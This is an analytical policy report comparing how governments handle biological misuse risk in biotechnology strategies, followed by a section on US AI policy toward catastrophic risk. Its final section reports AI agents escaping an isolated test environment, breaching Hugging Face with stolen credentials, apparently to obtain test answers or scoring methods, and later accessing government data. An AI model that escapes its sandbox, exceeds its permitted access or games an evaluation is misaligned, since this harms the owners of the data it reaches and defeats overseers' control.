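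Some of those experts had direct access to policymakers. In December 2025 the British think tank the Centre for Long-Term Resilience published a cost-benefit analysis of DNA screening. Two months later Lord Vallance, the minister who chairs DSIT's advisory panel on responsible innovation, told parliament that the think tank belonged to the panel and had been invited to present the analysis to it (Parallel Parliament's *Genetics* (2026)). By July the government had promised a decision on compulsory screening, which suggests but doesn't prove that the think tank influenced it. In Brussels, another think tank, the Centre for Future Generations, made biosecurity one of four themes in its submission on the Biotech Act. Before the Commission published its proposal, members of the European Parliament had also called for biosecurity safeguards for synthetic biology, according to the trade publication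 Cultivated X.

AI made the experts' case more urgent. In its 2026 report, the UK government warned that AI, cheaper DNA synthesis and robotic laboratories together give more people the skills to do high-risk research at low cost. Its plans for legislation mention AI-enabled biology, and its AI institute now reports on what advanced models can do in biology. The EU has linked AI to misuse controls less directly, although the Commission proposed such controls in the same bill in which it promoted AI for biotechnology.

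Britain and the EU reached this point without a focusing event involving synthetic DNA. The British report covers another risk that did have one, plants that contain lethal toxins. The man who murdered three girls in Southport in 2024 had also made ricin, a poison from castor beans. Following the inquiry into the murders, the government is considering whether to regulate such plants. In this instance, expert warnings have taken DNA screening about as far through government review as a real case has taken toxic plants, though neither review has yet produced a law.

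### Objections and replies

Companies are at least paying attention to the misuse chapter, since ASEBIO (2026), the Spanish biotechnology association, gave the chapter its own section in an analysis of the amendments. Industry's main worry is cost. Small firms told the Commission that they already face high regulatory costs. Screening would add to these, and a small DNA supplier would have fewer orders over which to spread the cost of software and trained staff. The Commission answers that one European rule would be cheaper than many national ones for a company that sells across borders. The extra burden may also be modest because, according to Hopkins, American market-access requirements may lead foreign suppliers to screen anyway to keep their American customers. But Hopkins warns of regulatory capture, in which companies gain too much influence over the rules that bind them. Large suppliers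 might, for instance, press for standards that their smaller rivals can't afford.

Biosecurity specialists disagree about how well Britain is doing. In *The UK Has a Solid Biological Security Strategy*, Mauroni judges the plan well executed, with clear language and achievable objectives. King's College London's *Britain's biological security strategy* also finds that the government is putting it into practice "at some pace", but cautions that new capabilities won't be enough without partnerships to use them. Both assessments are fair to the programme as a whole, which mostly concerns detecting and responding to disease. They are less reassuring about screening, because suppliers can legally ignore the guidance, and the customers most worth checking have good reason to seek out suppliers that do.

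The European proposal has a different weakness. Officials can only list a product once they recognise it as dangerous, so a harmful protein that AI has redesigned could go unlisted. EU lawmakers usually address this kind of objection by making annexes easier to update than the law itself. That helps if somebody has the staff and expertise to keep the list current.

Environmental critics object to the whole approach. Meshaka (2026) argues in *Biotech Act* that the Commission talks about balancing innovation with safety but mainly wants competitiveness and investment. The Commission says its faster permits for strategic projects are designed to leave environmental, health and safety standards unchanged. It is harder to say the same of the directive. The Commission proposed lighter risk assessments, exemptions from monitoring and an end to regular reviews of approvals, according to *GM microbes*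 (2026) by Save Our Seeds, a group that campaigns against the changes. Parliament voted to keep monitoring and to review each approval after ten years, but accepted a fast track for a narrower group of microbes. The microbiologist Gabriele Berg told *Die Zeit* that scientists still know far too little about the ecosystems involved.

If both texts pass, the EU will have stricter rules on misuse and looser ones on environmental release. India has nearly the opposite combination, with binding rules on releases and none on DNA orders. A government's attention to one kind of biological risk therefore does not reliably predict how it treats another.

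### The four checks

Britain names deliberate misuse as a risk and assigns responsibility for it to particular departments. It also spends heavily on biological security, although the progress report gives no separate budget for screening. Its statutes on weapons and dangerous pathogens bind everyone, including private companies, so it deals well with the risk that someone will steal or keep a known pathogen. It fails on synthetic DNA because its screening rules are voluntary. "Neglect" would be too harsh a word for now, since the government has acknowledged the question and set a deadline of July 2027 for answering it. The word would be fairer if that deadline passed without a decision.

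The EU's main biotechnology growth bill includes a chapter on misuse. National authorities would probably do most of the enforcement, so adequate staffing and funding would depend on 27 governments. The bill's investment scheme is for biotechnology companies, not the officials who would inspect them. The EU also falls short on synthetic DNA because its binding rules don't exist yet. If the misuse chapter survives the negotiations, though, it will apply to the private companies the bill is meant to help, which American policy doesn't adequately cover.

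## Why biotechnology strategies leave misuse out: the explanations compared

The six governments examined so far differ greatly in wealth, politics and law, but none has a law in force that clearly requires every DNA supplier to check its orders. Most of their growth plans contain little about deliberate misuse. These two facts need separate explanations, because the ministry that writes a growth plan can leave misuse out while another ministry deals with it.

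The omission of misuse from the plans is fairly easy to explain. The officials who write them have other responsibilities, and when they consider risk at all, they tend to think of public hostility to genetically modified crops. The lack of laws is harder to explain. The best-supported reason is that governments usually make binding rules after an accident or attack, and no known attacker has yet built a pathogen from mail-order DNA. Dual mandates, international rivalry and harm that falls abroad matter in some countries, but each fails to explain at least one of the six cases.

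### How widespread the omission is

Proestou, Schulz and Feindt (2023), in *A global analysis of bioeconomy visions in governmental bioeconomy strategies*, examined 78 policy documents from 50 countries. They identified 227 goals, then measured how much of the goal-related text dealt with each kind of goal. Economic goals took up 66.7 per cent of the text, political, environmental and research goals each took up between 41 and 45 per cent, and social goals took up 36.1 per cent. A passage about jobs in clean energy could count as economic, social and environmental at once, so the shares add up to more than 100 per cent.

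Proestou and colleagues classed biosafety as an environmental subject. It ranked seventh of eight, with 5.9 per cent of the environmental text, or very roughly 2.5 per cent of all the text about goals. Their article discusses no goal of preventing theft or deliberate misuse. The political goals, where one might expect one, mostly concerned the state's capacity to support the industry, regulation suited to it and less dependence on foreign supplies.

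These figures exaggerate the problem somewhat. Only 19 of the 78 documents were biotechnology policies, and 16 were about bioenergy. People writing a plan to turn sugar cane into fuel have no reason to discuss engineered viruses. The researchers also counted only goals, so they could have missed passages that described misuse without promising to prevent it. Their sample ends in 2020, before China's bioeconomy plan and the European Biotech Act.

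The National Academies' review of seven international bioeconomy documents provides similar evidence on a much smaller scale, since none of the seven addressed dual-use research. But National Academies staff also found that only one covered risk assessment and only one covered the assessment of benefits. The documents contain little assessment of any kind, so the omission of misuse may not reflect a particular decision to avoid the subject.

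An omission from a plan matters less if the law covers misuse. The Global Health Security Index, which NTI and Johns Hopkins University produce, gives a rough idea of how often it does. One of its indicators covers whether a country has assessed its dual-use research, regulates it, has an agency in charge of it and requires DNA suppliers to screen. *Biosecurity-by-Design to Safeguard Emerging Bioeconomies* (Dhaliwal, Kleefeldt and Klein, 2023) gives the world average for 2021 as 2.7 out of 100 and counts only 12 countries with such measures. GHS Index's *Global preparedness* (2021) gives 2.6 for the same indicator, far below the scores for biosafety (20.9) and biosecurity (18.7), which are also low.

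Dhaliwal and colleagues also picked out 15 countries with large or growing bioeconomies, and ten of them scored zero. *Awareness of the dual-use dilemma in scientific research* (Flores-Coronado, Alanis-Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reports scores of 50 for the United States and Canada and 33.3 for Britain and Brazil. All four are among the 15, so only one other country can have scored above zero. At least two of India, Singapore and China must have scored zero, which fits the gaps in their laws on synthetic DNA and dangerous research results.

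The Index has serious limits. *Global Health Security Index* (Bell and Nuzzo, 2021) uses data gathered between August 2020 and June 2021, before Britain's screening guidance and India's 2024 laboratory guidelines. It gives credit only for measures that could be verified from public sources, and Flores-Coronado and colleagues note the criticism that this favours rich countries. High scores also don't guarantee good performance, since the United States ranked first overall in 2019 and 2021 but handled COVID-19 badly.

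Even so, hidden rules probably don't explain most of the zeros, because a company can hardly obey a screening rule it has never seen. NTI has newer figures for Africa, and reports an average of 1.9 there for dual-use research in 2026.

### The ministry's job

Voters and ministers judge a science or industry department by investment, jobs and new products. Its officials have little to gain from raising a danger that the interior or defence ministry handles, and they may know little about it. If this is why plans omit misuse, we would expect officials to write about it once somebody makes it their job.

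That is roughly what happened in Britain. The 2023 security strategy made DSIT responsible for DNA screening, and DSIT issued its guidance the following year. Worries about AI and pandemics were growing at the same time, so we can't be sure that the new responsibility led to the guidance.

India's Department of Biotechnology covered dual-use research in its laboratory guidelines but not in its growth policy of the same year. The department's knowledge of the risk can't have changed much between the two, so its officials probably felt that misuse didn't belong in a growth policy.

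Even China's chapter on biosecurity fits this explanation quite well. It deals mostly with epidemics, and neither the police nor the defence ministry helps coordinate the plan.

Growth ministries can take on subjects outside their usual work. Proestou and colleagues found that economic goals took up 1.9 times as much text as environmental ones in documents from before 2016, but only 1.3 times as much in those from 2016 onwards. The United Nations had adopted its Sustainable Development Goals in 2015, and 48 per cent of the later documents cited them. Academics and campaigners had also challenged the claim that a bioeconomy would be good for the environment. Misuse seems to have had no comparable international targets and no campaign of that size. Even the environmental change may be partly cosmetic, since other studies have found that the new goals often brought no extra money.

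The ministry's job is to promote biotechnology, which helps explain why its plan leaves out misuse, but explains the gap in the law much less well. If a sensible division of labour were the only cause, the security ministries would have closed that gap themselves. In the United States, officials responsible for security have described in writing the gap in the law's coverage of private laboratories, and it is still open.

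### Risk as public acceptance

Growth ministries do worry about one risk, that people will reject their products. The largest group of social goals Proestou and colleagues found was about behaviour, mostly whether people would accept bio-based products and production methods. Goals about public understanding were often meant to increase acceptance too. British planners had the same worry in 2012, as did Indian planners in 2026.

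In parts of Latin America, the debate over modified crops has taken up much of the political attention given to biotechnology. Speakers at the National Academies workshops said that the Mexican government withdrew its support for developing modified crops, while Peru has banned transgenic seeds until 2035. Mónica Chávez González of the Autonomous University of Coahuila said that the risks and benefits of research were not on the Mexican government's "radar". Another participant said that Mexican officials audit private laboratories but not universities, where much of the research takes place.

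This history has affected what the rules cover. *Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2026), a study by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, compared the published rules of ten G20 members with American ones. Japan has containment rules for genetically modified organisms, but GAO found no general Japanese document on laboratory safety that also covered unmodified ones. Japan does have guidelines on some high-risk agents, and its officials said that research institutes generally take the rules on modified organisms into account in other work. But natural pathogens can be just as deadly as engineered ones, so a government that regulates only modified organisms will miss some of the most dangerous work.

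Treating risk as a matter of public acceptance may also discourage ministries from mentioning misuse at all. A minister who wants people to trust synthetic biology can answer fears about food with public dialogue and labelling, but explaining how a terrorist might use the technology would probably make people more nervous.

The explanation best fits India, Britain before 2023 and the EU, which regulated genetically modified organisms for decades without requiring anyone to screen DNA orders. It is a poor fit for the United States, where modified crops spread with much less resistance and the White House still left misuse out of its 2012 plan.

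### What scientists know

Ministries depend on scientists for advice about biotechnology, and many scientists have never heard of dual-use research. At the start of a biosecurity workshop run by SynBio Africa, more than 90 per cent of attendees were unfamiliar with the term "dual-use research of concern", according to Dhaliwal and colleagues. People who sign up for an introductory workshop probably know less than specialists, so the figure may not hold for African biologists in general.

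Evidence from scientific publishing is less open to that objection. Flores-Coronado and colleagues describe a 2014 study of 216 life-science journals from Brazil, Mexico, Argentina and Chile. None had a written policy on dual-use research, although many gave authors ethical guidance on other matters, such as plagiarism and the use of animals.

Low awareness could well explain why some governments never name the risk. It is a less convincing explanation for missing laws in countries with well-informed experts. American scientists have debated dangerous experiments in public since at least 2004, and the H5N1 dispute made the front pages. Government neglect may also cause low awareness, since scientists have little reason to learn about a subject if no funder, journal or regulator asks them about it. Espona, a member of the workshops' planning committee, found that scientists in the four countries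 she discussed knew "very, very little" about existing rules but were willing to follow them.

### Dual mandates and the Atomic Energy Commission

India's Department of Biotechnology promotes the biotechnology industry and also houses part of its safety review. Critics of such arrangements often recommend separating the two jobs, as the United States did with nuclear power.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to continue the weapons programme, encourage private companies to use nuclear energy, and protect the public from the hazards of commercial reactors. A history published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which later took over the safety work, describes these roles as "in many respects inseparable and incompatible". The AEC put its military and promotional duties first, and people gradually stopped trusting it on safety. It tried to fix the problem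 internally by giving regulation its own director in 1961 and its own premises in 1963.

That didn't satisfy the critics or, eventually, the AEC, which asked Congress in 1973 for a legal separation. President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974. The act divided the AEC into the NRC, which would regulate, and a separate agency for energy research and development (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025). The NRC opened in January 1975 with no duty to promote nuclear power.

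Four years later, in March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The Kemeny Commission's official *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* found that the NRC was so preoccupied with licensing plants that it had not given "primary consideration to overall safety issues". One NRC commissioner thought the agency was still "fundamentally geared to trying to nurture a growing industry".

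Several of the inquiry's findings show how promotion can survive the removal of a promotional duty:

- The full safety review came only when a plant applied for its operating licence. By then the owner had spent or committed hundreds of millions of dollars, so regulators were reluctant to order major changes.
- When a problem affected many plants, the NRC could label it "generic" and license each plant without solving it. Some of these problems stayed open for years.
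- From 1975 the NRC considered requiring extra instruments to help operators diagnose an accident, but opposition from the industry's trade association delayed them.
- Shortly before the accident, the plant's main inspector completed an inspection by reading records and interviewing staff, without physically examining any equipment.

The operators' training met the standards of the NRC, an independent agency, but according to Time's *Energy*, the inquiry found those standards "shallow".

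After separation, safety was the NRC's main task, so investigators could fault it for putting licensing first, and it couldn't answer that Congress had also told it to build up the industry. But the staff's habits, the timing of reviews and the industry's influence all outlasted the AEC. The inquiry examined one failure at a four-year-old regulator, so it can't show whether the old agency would have done better or worse. It is good evidence that separation isn't sufficient, but not that it's useless.

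The biotechnology cases suggest that dual mandates explain little about why strategies neglect misuse in particular. Singapore's laboratory regulator is separate from its investment agencies, yet Singapore still has no clear rule on DNA orders. In Britain, DSIT is responsible for both promotion and regulation, and it wrote the country's screening guidance. A conflict of interest may make an agency slow to enforce a duty, but most of these countries have not given any agency that duty.

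### When most of the harm falls abroad

A pandemic that starts with one country's negligence can kill people everywhere. Economists call this kind of harm a spillover, and it gives each government a reason to spend too little on prevention.

Suppose, for example, there is a 1 per cent chance each year of an engineered pandemic that costs the world $1 trillion, so the average loss is $10 billion a year. For $200 million a year, one country could adopt safeguards that cut the chance by a tenth, to 0.9 per cent, saving the world an average of $1 billion a year. But that country would pay the full $200 million, and its government would probably count only the losses that its own people avoid.

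| Share of the loss the country would bear | Its average yearly gain | Gain after paying $200 million |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $50 million | −$150 million |
| 20% | $200 million | 0 |
| 25% | $250 million | $50 million |
| 100% (the whole world) | $1 billion | $800 million |

A country that would bear 5 per cent of the loss declines to pay the full $200 million to prevent it, because the country would gain only $50 million, although the world would be much better off if it paid. If twenty such countries split the bill, each would pay $10 million and gain $50 million. Without an agreement, each has a reason to wait for the others to pay.

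A country that would bear 25 per cent of the losses should pay even if it ignores harm to foreigners. The United States, with about a quarter of the world's output, would be in this position if losses roughly followed economic output. Spillover alone therefore cannot explain neglect by large states. Singapore has one of the strictest laboratory laws of the six, although on this reasoning it should have done very little, since it produces well under 1 per cent of world output. The likely reason is that a virus that leaks from a laboratory in a crowded city reaches people nearby first, whereas someone who orders DNA from a Singaporean company could attack any country.

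Politicians' short time in office may explain some of the neglect that spillover doesn't. In the example, the chance of a pandemic during a five-year term is about 4.9 per cent without the safeguards and 4.4 per cent with them, so a minister who pays for them will almost certainly leave office without any visible benefit from the spending.

The result also depends heavily on the assumed yearly chance. If it were 0.2 per cent instead of 1 per cent, the safeguards would save the whole world only $200 million a year, which is what they cost. A government that believed the lower figure could refuse to pay without being selfish or short-sighted, and nobody has good enough data to prove it wrong.

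### Rivalry between states

A government may also fear that safeguards will slow its own companies but not a rival's. The American biotechnology commission of 2025 fits this explanation, since its main answer to the danger from China was that the United States should move faster.

Europe is the best counterexample to the idea that rivalry makes strategies leave misuse out. The European Commission wrote the Biotech Act because it feared falling behind the United States and other competitors, yet the same bill has a chapter on misuse. President Trump likewise suspended funding for dangerous experiments in an order that called for global leadership. The omission can also occur without intense rivalry, since the American plan of 2012 set security aside before competition with China had come to dominate biotechnology policy.

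Rivalry seems to change what officials mean by security more than it stops them from considering it. In a 2026 commentary for ORF Middle East, Lakshmy Ramakrishnan argues that outsiders struggle to tell civilian from military biotechnology because vaccine and weapons laboratories use much of the same equipment and knowledge. Growth in one state's biotechnology can therefore look like a threat to another, which responds with restrictions. Ramakrishnan's main example is the Biosecure Act, which Trump signed in December 2025. It requires officials to list biotechnology companies that pose a security risk, such as those associated with the Chinese military.

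A list of suspect Chinese companies may protect American data and supply chains, but it does not stop an American customer from ordering dangerous DNA from an American supplier. Ramakrishnan also warns that when states cut back scientific cooperation, risky work may move to places with less oversight. This is plausible, but the commentary includes no measured case of it.

### Rules that follow accidents and attacks

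Binding rules in the six cases have often followed a focusing event. American controls on dangerous pathogens became much stricter after the anthrax letters. Kavita Berger said at the National Academies workshops that concerns about terrorism drove many of the policies on dual-use research. Singapore and China tightened their laboratory rules after researchers caught SARS at work. All three governments dealt most thoroughly with the kind of harm they had just seen.

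If any frightening event were enough to improve oversight of dual-use research, COVID-19, by far the largest biological disaster in a century, should have improved it everywhere. The 2021 GHS Index concluded that governments had not given priority to managing large-scale biological events even when "confronted with a global pandemic". That conclusion was early, since the data ended in mid-2021.

The figures for Africa cover a longer period. According to the GHS Index's *Tracking Progress and Building Resilience* (2026), the continent's average score for overall preparedness rose from 32.4 in 2021 to 41.5 in 2026, with gains in laboratories, disease surveillance and emergency response, capacities that governments had lacked during the pandemic. The average score for dual-use research oversight, which would have done little for a country short of tests and hospital beds, was still only 1.9.

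Flores-Coronado and colleagues also argue that misuse is neglected because it is more abstract than laboratory accidents and harder to write into law. Officials can specify a filter, a lock or a training course to prevent accidents. But to restrict misuse, legislators have to imagine an attacker, guess which knowledge would help and then restrict it without stopping useful research. They would learn many of those details from an actual attack.

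Britain and the EU have taken up DNA screening without such an event, so expert warnings can evidently put misuse on the agenda, but so far they have led only to voluntary guidance and a bill. China's Biosecurity Law is only a partial exception, because legislators had planned it before COVID-19 but passed it during the pandemic. Governments don't seem to need an event to notice a risk, but one helps a great deal in getting a law passed.

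### When the state wants the capability

All the explanations so far assume that governments want to prevent misuse, but the Soviet government wanted biological weapons. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, dates the start of its programme to about 1928, when military scientists worked with natural pathogens. Around 1972 the leadership decided to use genetic engineering to make bacteria and viruses better suited to war. The Soviet Union also signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, in 1972.

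Much of the new work took place in Biopreparat, a network of nominally civilian institutes. FAS's *Biopreparat* describes it as a pharmaceutical and vaccine company that served as a cover, with about 40 research and production sites. Roughly half the staff developed weapons, and the rest worked on cures and antidotes. By the 1980s Biopreparat was also responsible for most Soviet biotechnology production, so its civilian side was a real industry as well as a cover.

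Soviet scientists had their own reasons to take part. Soviet biology had fallen far behind, and according to Zilinskas some of them decided to "play the military card" by stressing the military value of genetic engineering so that the state would bring it into Soviet science. Promoting biotechnology and preparing for biological war were largely the same policy.

The programme's existence is much more certain than the motives behind it. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had violated the treaty, but the official documents are still secret, and Zilinskas relies largely on former Biopreparat staff, who weren't cleared to know how the top leaders reached their decisions.

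The Soviet Union is the worst case for anyone judging governments by their published rules. It had accepted a binding international ban on biological weapons and had a large vaccine industry, and neither fact revealed its secret weapons programme. But its example doesn't explain much about the six governments. The United States ended its offensive programme in 1969, and nothing in the Indian, Singaporean or European record suggests that officials left misuse out of growth plans to hide weapons work. China is harder for outsiders to judge, partly because it deliberately links civilian and military research.

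A milder form of the motive is more common. Armed forces want vaccines, better battlefield medicine and protection against biological attack. NATO adopted a strategy on biotechnology and human enhancement in 2024. A government with military plans for biotechnology may see "dual-use" as a selling point and may be unwilling to let outsiders inspect its laboratories.

### When leaving misuse out is reasonable

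Some specialists think growth plans should concentrate on growth. One expert told Dhaliwal and colleagues that a country just starting a biotechnology sector should emphasise its promise and not dwell too much on the risks. This advice makes most sense where scientists understand the hazards well, as when they use harmless strains of the bacterium *E. coli* to make proteins. Security measures also have drawbacks. The same study found that strict export controls on genetic material substantially delay research.

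At the National Academies workshops, Shambhavi Naik made a related argument about large biological datasets. Anthrax and Ebola already exist, so an attacker doesn't need to engineer anything, and a government that restricts data out of fear "might be stopping a good thing". This is a strong argument against restricting whole fields of research, but a weaker one against DNA screening, which is partly meant to stop people from ordering the genes of existing pathogens.

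Safeguards don't always hold back an industry. Dhaliwal and colleagues cite iGEM, an international student competition that requires teams to consider safety and security when designing their projects. More than 150 start-ups have come out of it. But iGEM forbids work with hazardous organisms, so its success is weak evidence about how much safeguards would burden a company that needs to handle them.

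The other defence is that rules exist elsewhere, and GAO's comparison lets us test this beyond the six cases. The defence is usually right about laboratory accidents. Nine of the ten G20 members had published documents at least somewhat comparable to American ones on assessing risks, running a biosafety programme and training staff. The defence is much weaker for misuse. GAO found nothing comparable on laboratory security programmes from Japan, South Africa or Britain in the documents that applied to all biological agents. Australia, China and the EU covered security, but GAO found no oversight of dual-use research in their provisions.

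GAO's general comparison measured countries against an American laboratory manual that is only advisory, and GAO didn't examine enforcement. It also acknowledged that some governments may keep their rules on the most dangerous agents secret. Britain's result looks worse than it should because its security law for pathogens covers a specific list of agents, so the general comparison left it out. These are good reasons not to use the findings to rank countries, but the findings still count against the claim that other laws generally take care of misuse.

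A ministry can fairly leave misuse out of a plan for biofuels, or out of a wider plan if it has checked that somebody else is dealing with the problem. The argument that the risk is low needs more care, because it rests on what an industry does now, and a growth plan is meant to change that. If India gets the automated laboratories and synthetic biology companies its planners want, the planners can't safely assume that the risk will stay this low.

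## United States AI policy: the race for leadership and catastrophic risk

Unlike most biotechnology growth plans, the main American growth plan for AI discusses deliberate misuse. It also proposes testing advanced models for national security dangers and researching why models behave as they do. But by late 2026 federal officials had turned few of these proposals into binding rules for companies. They had also done more about misuse than about models that pursue goals nobody gave them.

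### From Biden's order to Trump's

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on safe and trustworthy AI, on 30 October 2023. Its main measure against catastrophic risk concerned "dual-use foundation models", large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten public safety. The definition covered both misuse risks, where a model might help non-experts make biological and other weapons or enable powerful cyberattacks, and alignment risks, where a model might evade human control through deception.

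Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry. Developers had to tell the government when they were training a covered model, how they protected it from theft and how it performed in safety tests. The requirement initially applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Developers didn't need permission to release their models. A new AI Safety Institute within NIST, the standards agency, tested some models by agreement with the companies.

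Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan and told them to review everything that agencies had done under Biden's order, according to the text in Counsel Stack, a legal database. The Commerce Department hadn't finished its proposed rule to make the companies' reports quarterly, so no regular reporting requirement remained. Trump revoked Biden's bioeconomy order two months later.

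In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and made it the industry's main point of contact with the government as well as a tester of models. This is a dual mandate, though a mild one, since CAISI has no power to stop a company from releasing a model.

### What the Action Plan proposed

The White House published *Winning the Race* (2025), usually called the AI Action Plan, on 23 July 2025. The official website for *America's AI Action Plan* opens by saying that the country is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. The plan calls for less regulation, faster permits for data centres and more exports of American AI to allies. AEI's *The AI Action Plan* (2025) describes it as an executive-led strategy with "minimal reliance on Congress", and the law firm McDermott Will & Schulte's *White House releases ‘America’s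 AI Action Plan’* (2025) calls the plan's goals nonbinding.

The plan is more specific about biological misuse than the American, Indian or Chinese bioeconomy plans. The White House warned that AI could help malicious people make pathogens. It wanted every institution with federal research money to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders, and the government to enforce this instead of trusting suppliers' assurances.

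The White House also warned that the most powerful models might soon make it easier to carry out cyberattacks and develop weapons of mass destruction. It put CAISI in charge of testing for these dangers in partnership with the developers.

The plan comes closest to addressing alignment in its research proposals. The White House acknowledged that developers often can't explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes its behaviour hard to predict. It therefore proposed a programme, led by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and control (keeping a system within set limits). But the stated worry was that the armed forces couldn't rely on unpredictable systems when lives were at stake. The plan doesn't discuss models that pursue goals of their own.

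| Proposal | Lead body | New money in the plan | Duty on companies | Later federal action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening of synthetic DNA | White House science office | None | Only through federal research funding | Policy issued in November 2026 |
| Testing models for weapons and cyber risks | CAISI | None | None | Voluntary framework for cyber tests, finalized in August 2026 |
| Research on interpretability and control | DARPA, with CAISI and the National Science Foundation | None | None | No task in the June 2026 order on advanced models |

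The lack of new money may not matter much for the research, because DARPA has a large budget of its own. It matters more for CAISI, which needs to hire people whom AI companies pay very well.

DNA screening has gone furthest towards a binding rule, probably because the government could attach it to grants it was already making. Leading AI companies rely mainly on investors and customers for money, so federal research funding gives officials little leverage over them. The entry *2025 AI Action Plan* in AGORA, a database of AI policies, notes that the plan applies mainly to the government, not the private sector.

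### The June 2026 order

By the spring of 2026, the administration was more worried about AI that can find and exploit software flaws. Officials drafted an order under which companies would show the government their most advanced models before releasing them. Trump postponed the signing because he feared that such a policy could weaken the country's technological lead, according to Newsday (2026), but he signed a revised order on 2 June. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reported that the government would get about a month of early access, down from 90 days in an earlier draft.

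The text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out how this would work. Officials develop classified tests of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses the results to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. Hospitals, banks and utilities could then start fixing their systems before attackers have the same tools.

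All of this is voluntary, and Trump ruled out using the section to create any compulsory licence or approval for new models. The work is also "subject to the availability of appropriations". Commerce officials have only a consulting role in the section on testing, although a year earlier the Action Plan had put CAISI, part of their department, in charge of testing.

*Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026) presents the order as a sharp change, which is fair compared with January 2025, when Trump was dismantling Biden's scheme. But the new order covers only hacking, and companies can decline to take part, whereas Biden's required companies to report and also covered biological weapons and loss of control.

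One part of Trump's order, backed by criminal penalties, directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting anyone who uses AI, including AI agents, to break into computers. This addresses misuse by hackers but does little about an agent that breaks in unprompted, because the main federal hacking statute generally requires that a person acted knowingly or intentionally.

That month Trump also signed a memorandum on AI in the national security agencies. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) stresses that commanders and agency heads remain accountable for how they use AI. Accountable commanders have a reason to avoid unreliable systems, but they still need a way to recognise them.

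### Federal attempts to override state laws

States have acted faster than Congress on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. California passed a law in 2025 that requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model evades its developer's control, and to report critical safety incidents to the state. New York passed a similar law. These are the country's most direct binding rules on catastrophic AI risk. Federal politicians have repeatedly tried to override state AI rules.

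In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The Action Plan, published three weeks later, suggested that agencies consider a state's AI rules when awarding federal money. In December 2025 Trump signed an order that set up a group of Justice Department lawyers to challenge state AI laws in court. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) described these laws as "an inconsistent and costly compliance regime". A president can't repeal a state law by order, so the administration still needs judges to strike the laws down or Congress to override them.

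Some members of Congress have proposed limiting state power over AI in exchange for some new federal power. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In return, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would have to undergo audits twice a year. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. A safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

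In July, Restrepo (2026) wrote in *The FRONTIER Act Explained* that H.R. 9925 could become the first comprehensive federal framework for overseeing frontier AI. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft bill that would give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. By then, members of both chambers had introduced dozens of bills to regulate the industry or help it grow, according to Bullis (2026) in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*.

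None of this has produced a federal statute on frontier models. A July 2026 Congressional Research Service report, as summarised by the legislative news service Legis1, found that Congress had enacted no law giving regulators broad authority over AI. The pending AI bills, like those on DNA screening, lapse in early January. If Congress overrides state laws before it agrees on federal ones, the country could have fewer binding rules on catastrophic AI risk than it has now.

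### The attack on Hugging Face

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human direction, had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing the hacking skills of experimental models in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The agents got out, then used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw to reach Hugging Face's servers (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). According to the state, the breach involved about 700 agents and lasted two and a half days (Xinhua, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*). The agents reached five customer datasets.

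Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. The platform concluded that they were trying to get the answers to the test, while METR, an independent evaluator that investigated in August, thought their main aim was to learn how OpenAI scored the test. On either account, the cyberattack was a failure of alignment. A rule against malicious users would not have prevented it, because no malicious user was involved.

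The attack is the best candidate so far for a focusing event in AI policy, but work on the first federal measure to follow it had begun before the attack. The June order had given officials 60 days to design the voluntary testing framework, and the White House said on 3 August that the framework was final. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, reported that it was for testing hacking capabilities. The White House didn't disclose the document, the measures it would use or the starting date, according to Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. CBS News (2026), in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, reported that the framework was still unpublished in September.

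This framework probably would not have prevented the July attack. The models escaped while OpenAI was already testing how well they could hack. Such a test measures a model's skill, but not whether it will attack without being asked. The 30 days of government access also come shortly before a release, whereas these agents were experimental models inside the company.

On 29 September the White House unveiled an executive order on "super intelligence" and an accord with the industry. The vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Nextgov had just reported that OpenAI agents had accessed data from the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission, and had tried to hack an Education Department website. The administration still preferred cooperation,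 even after incidents involving the government's own systems.

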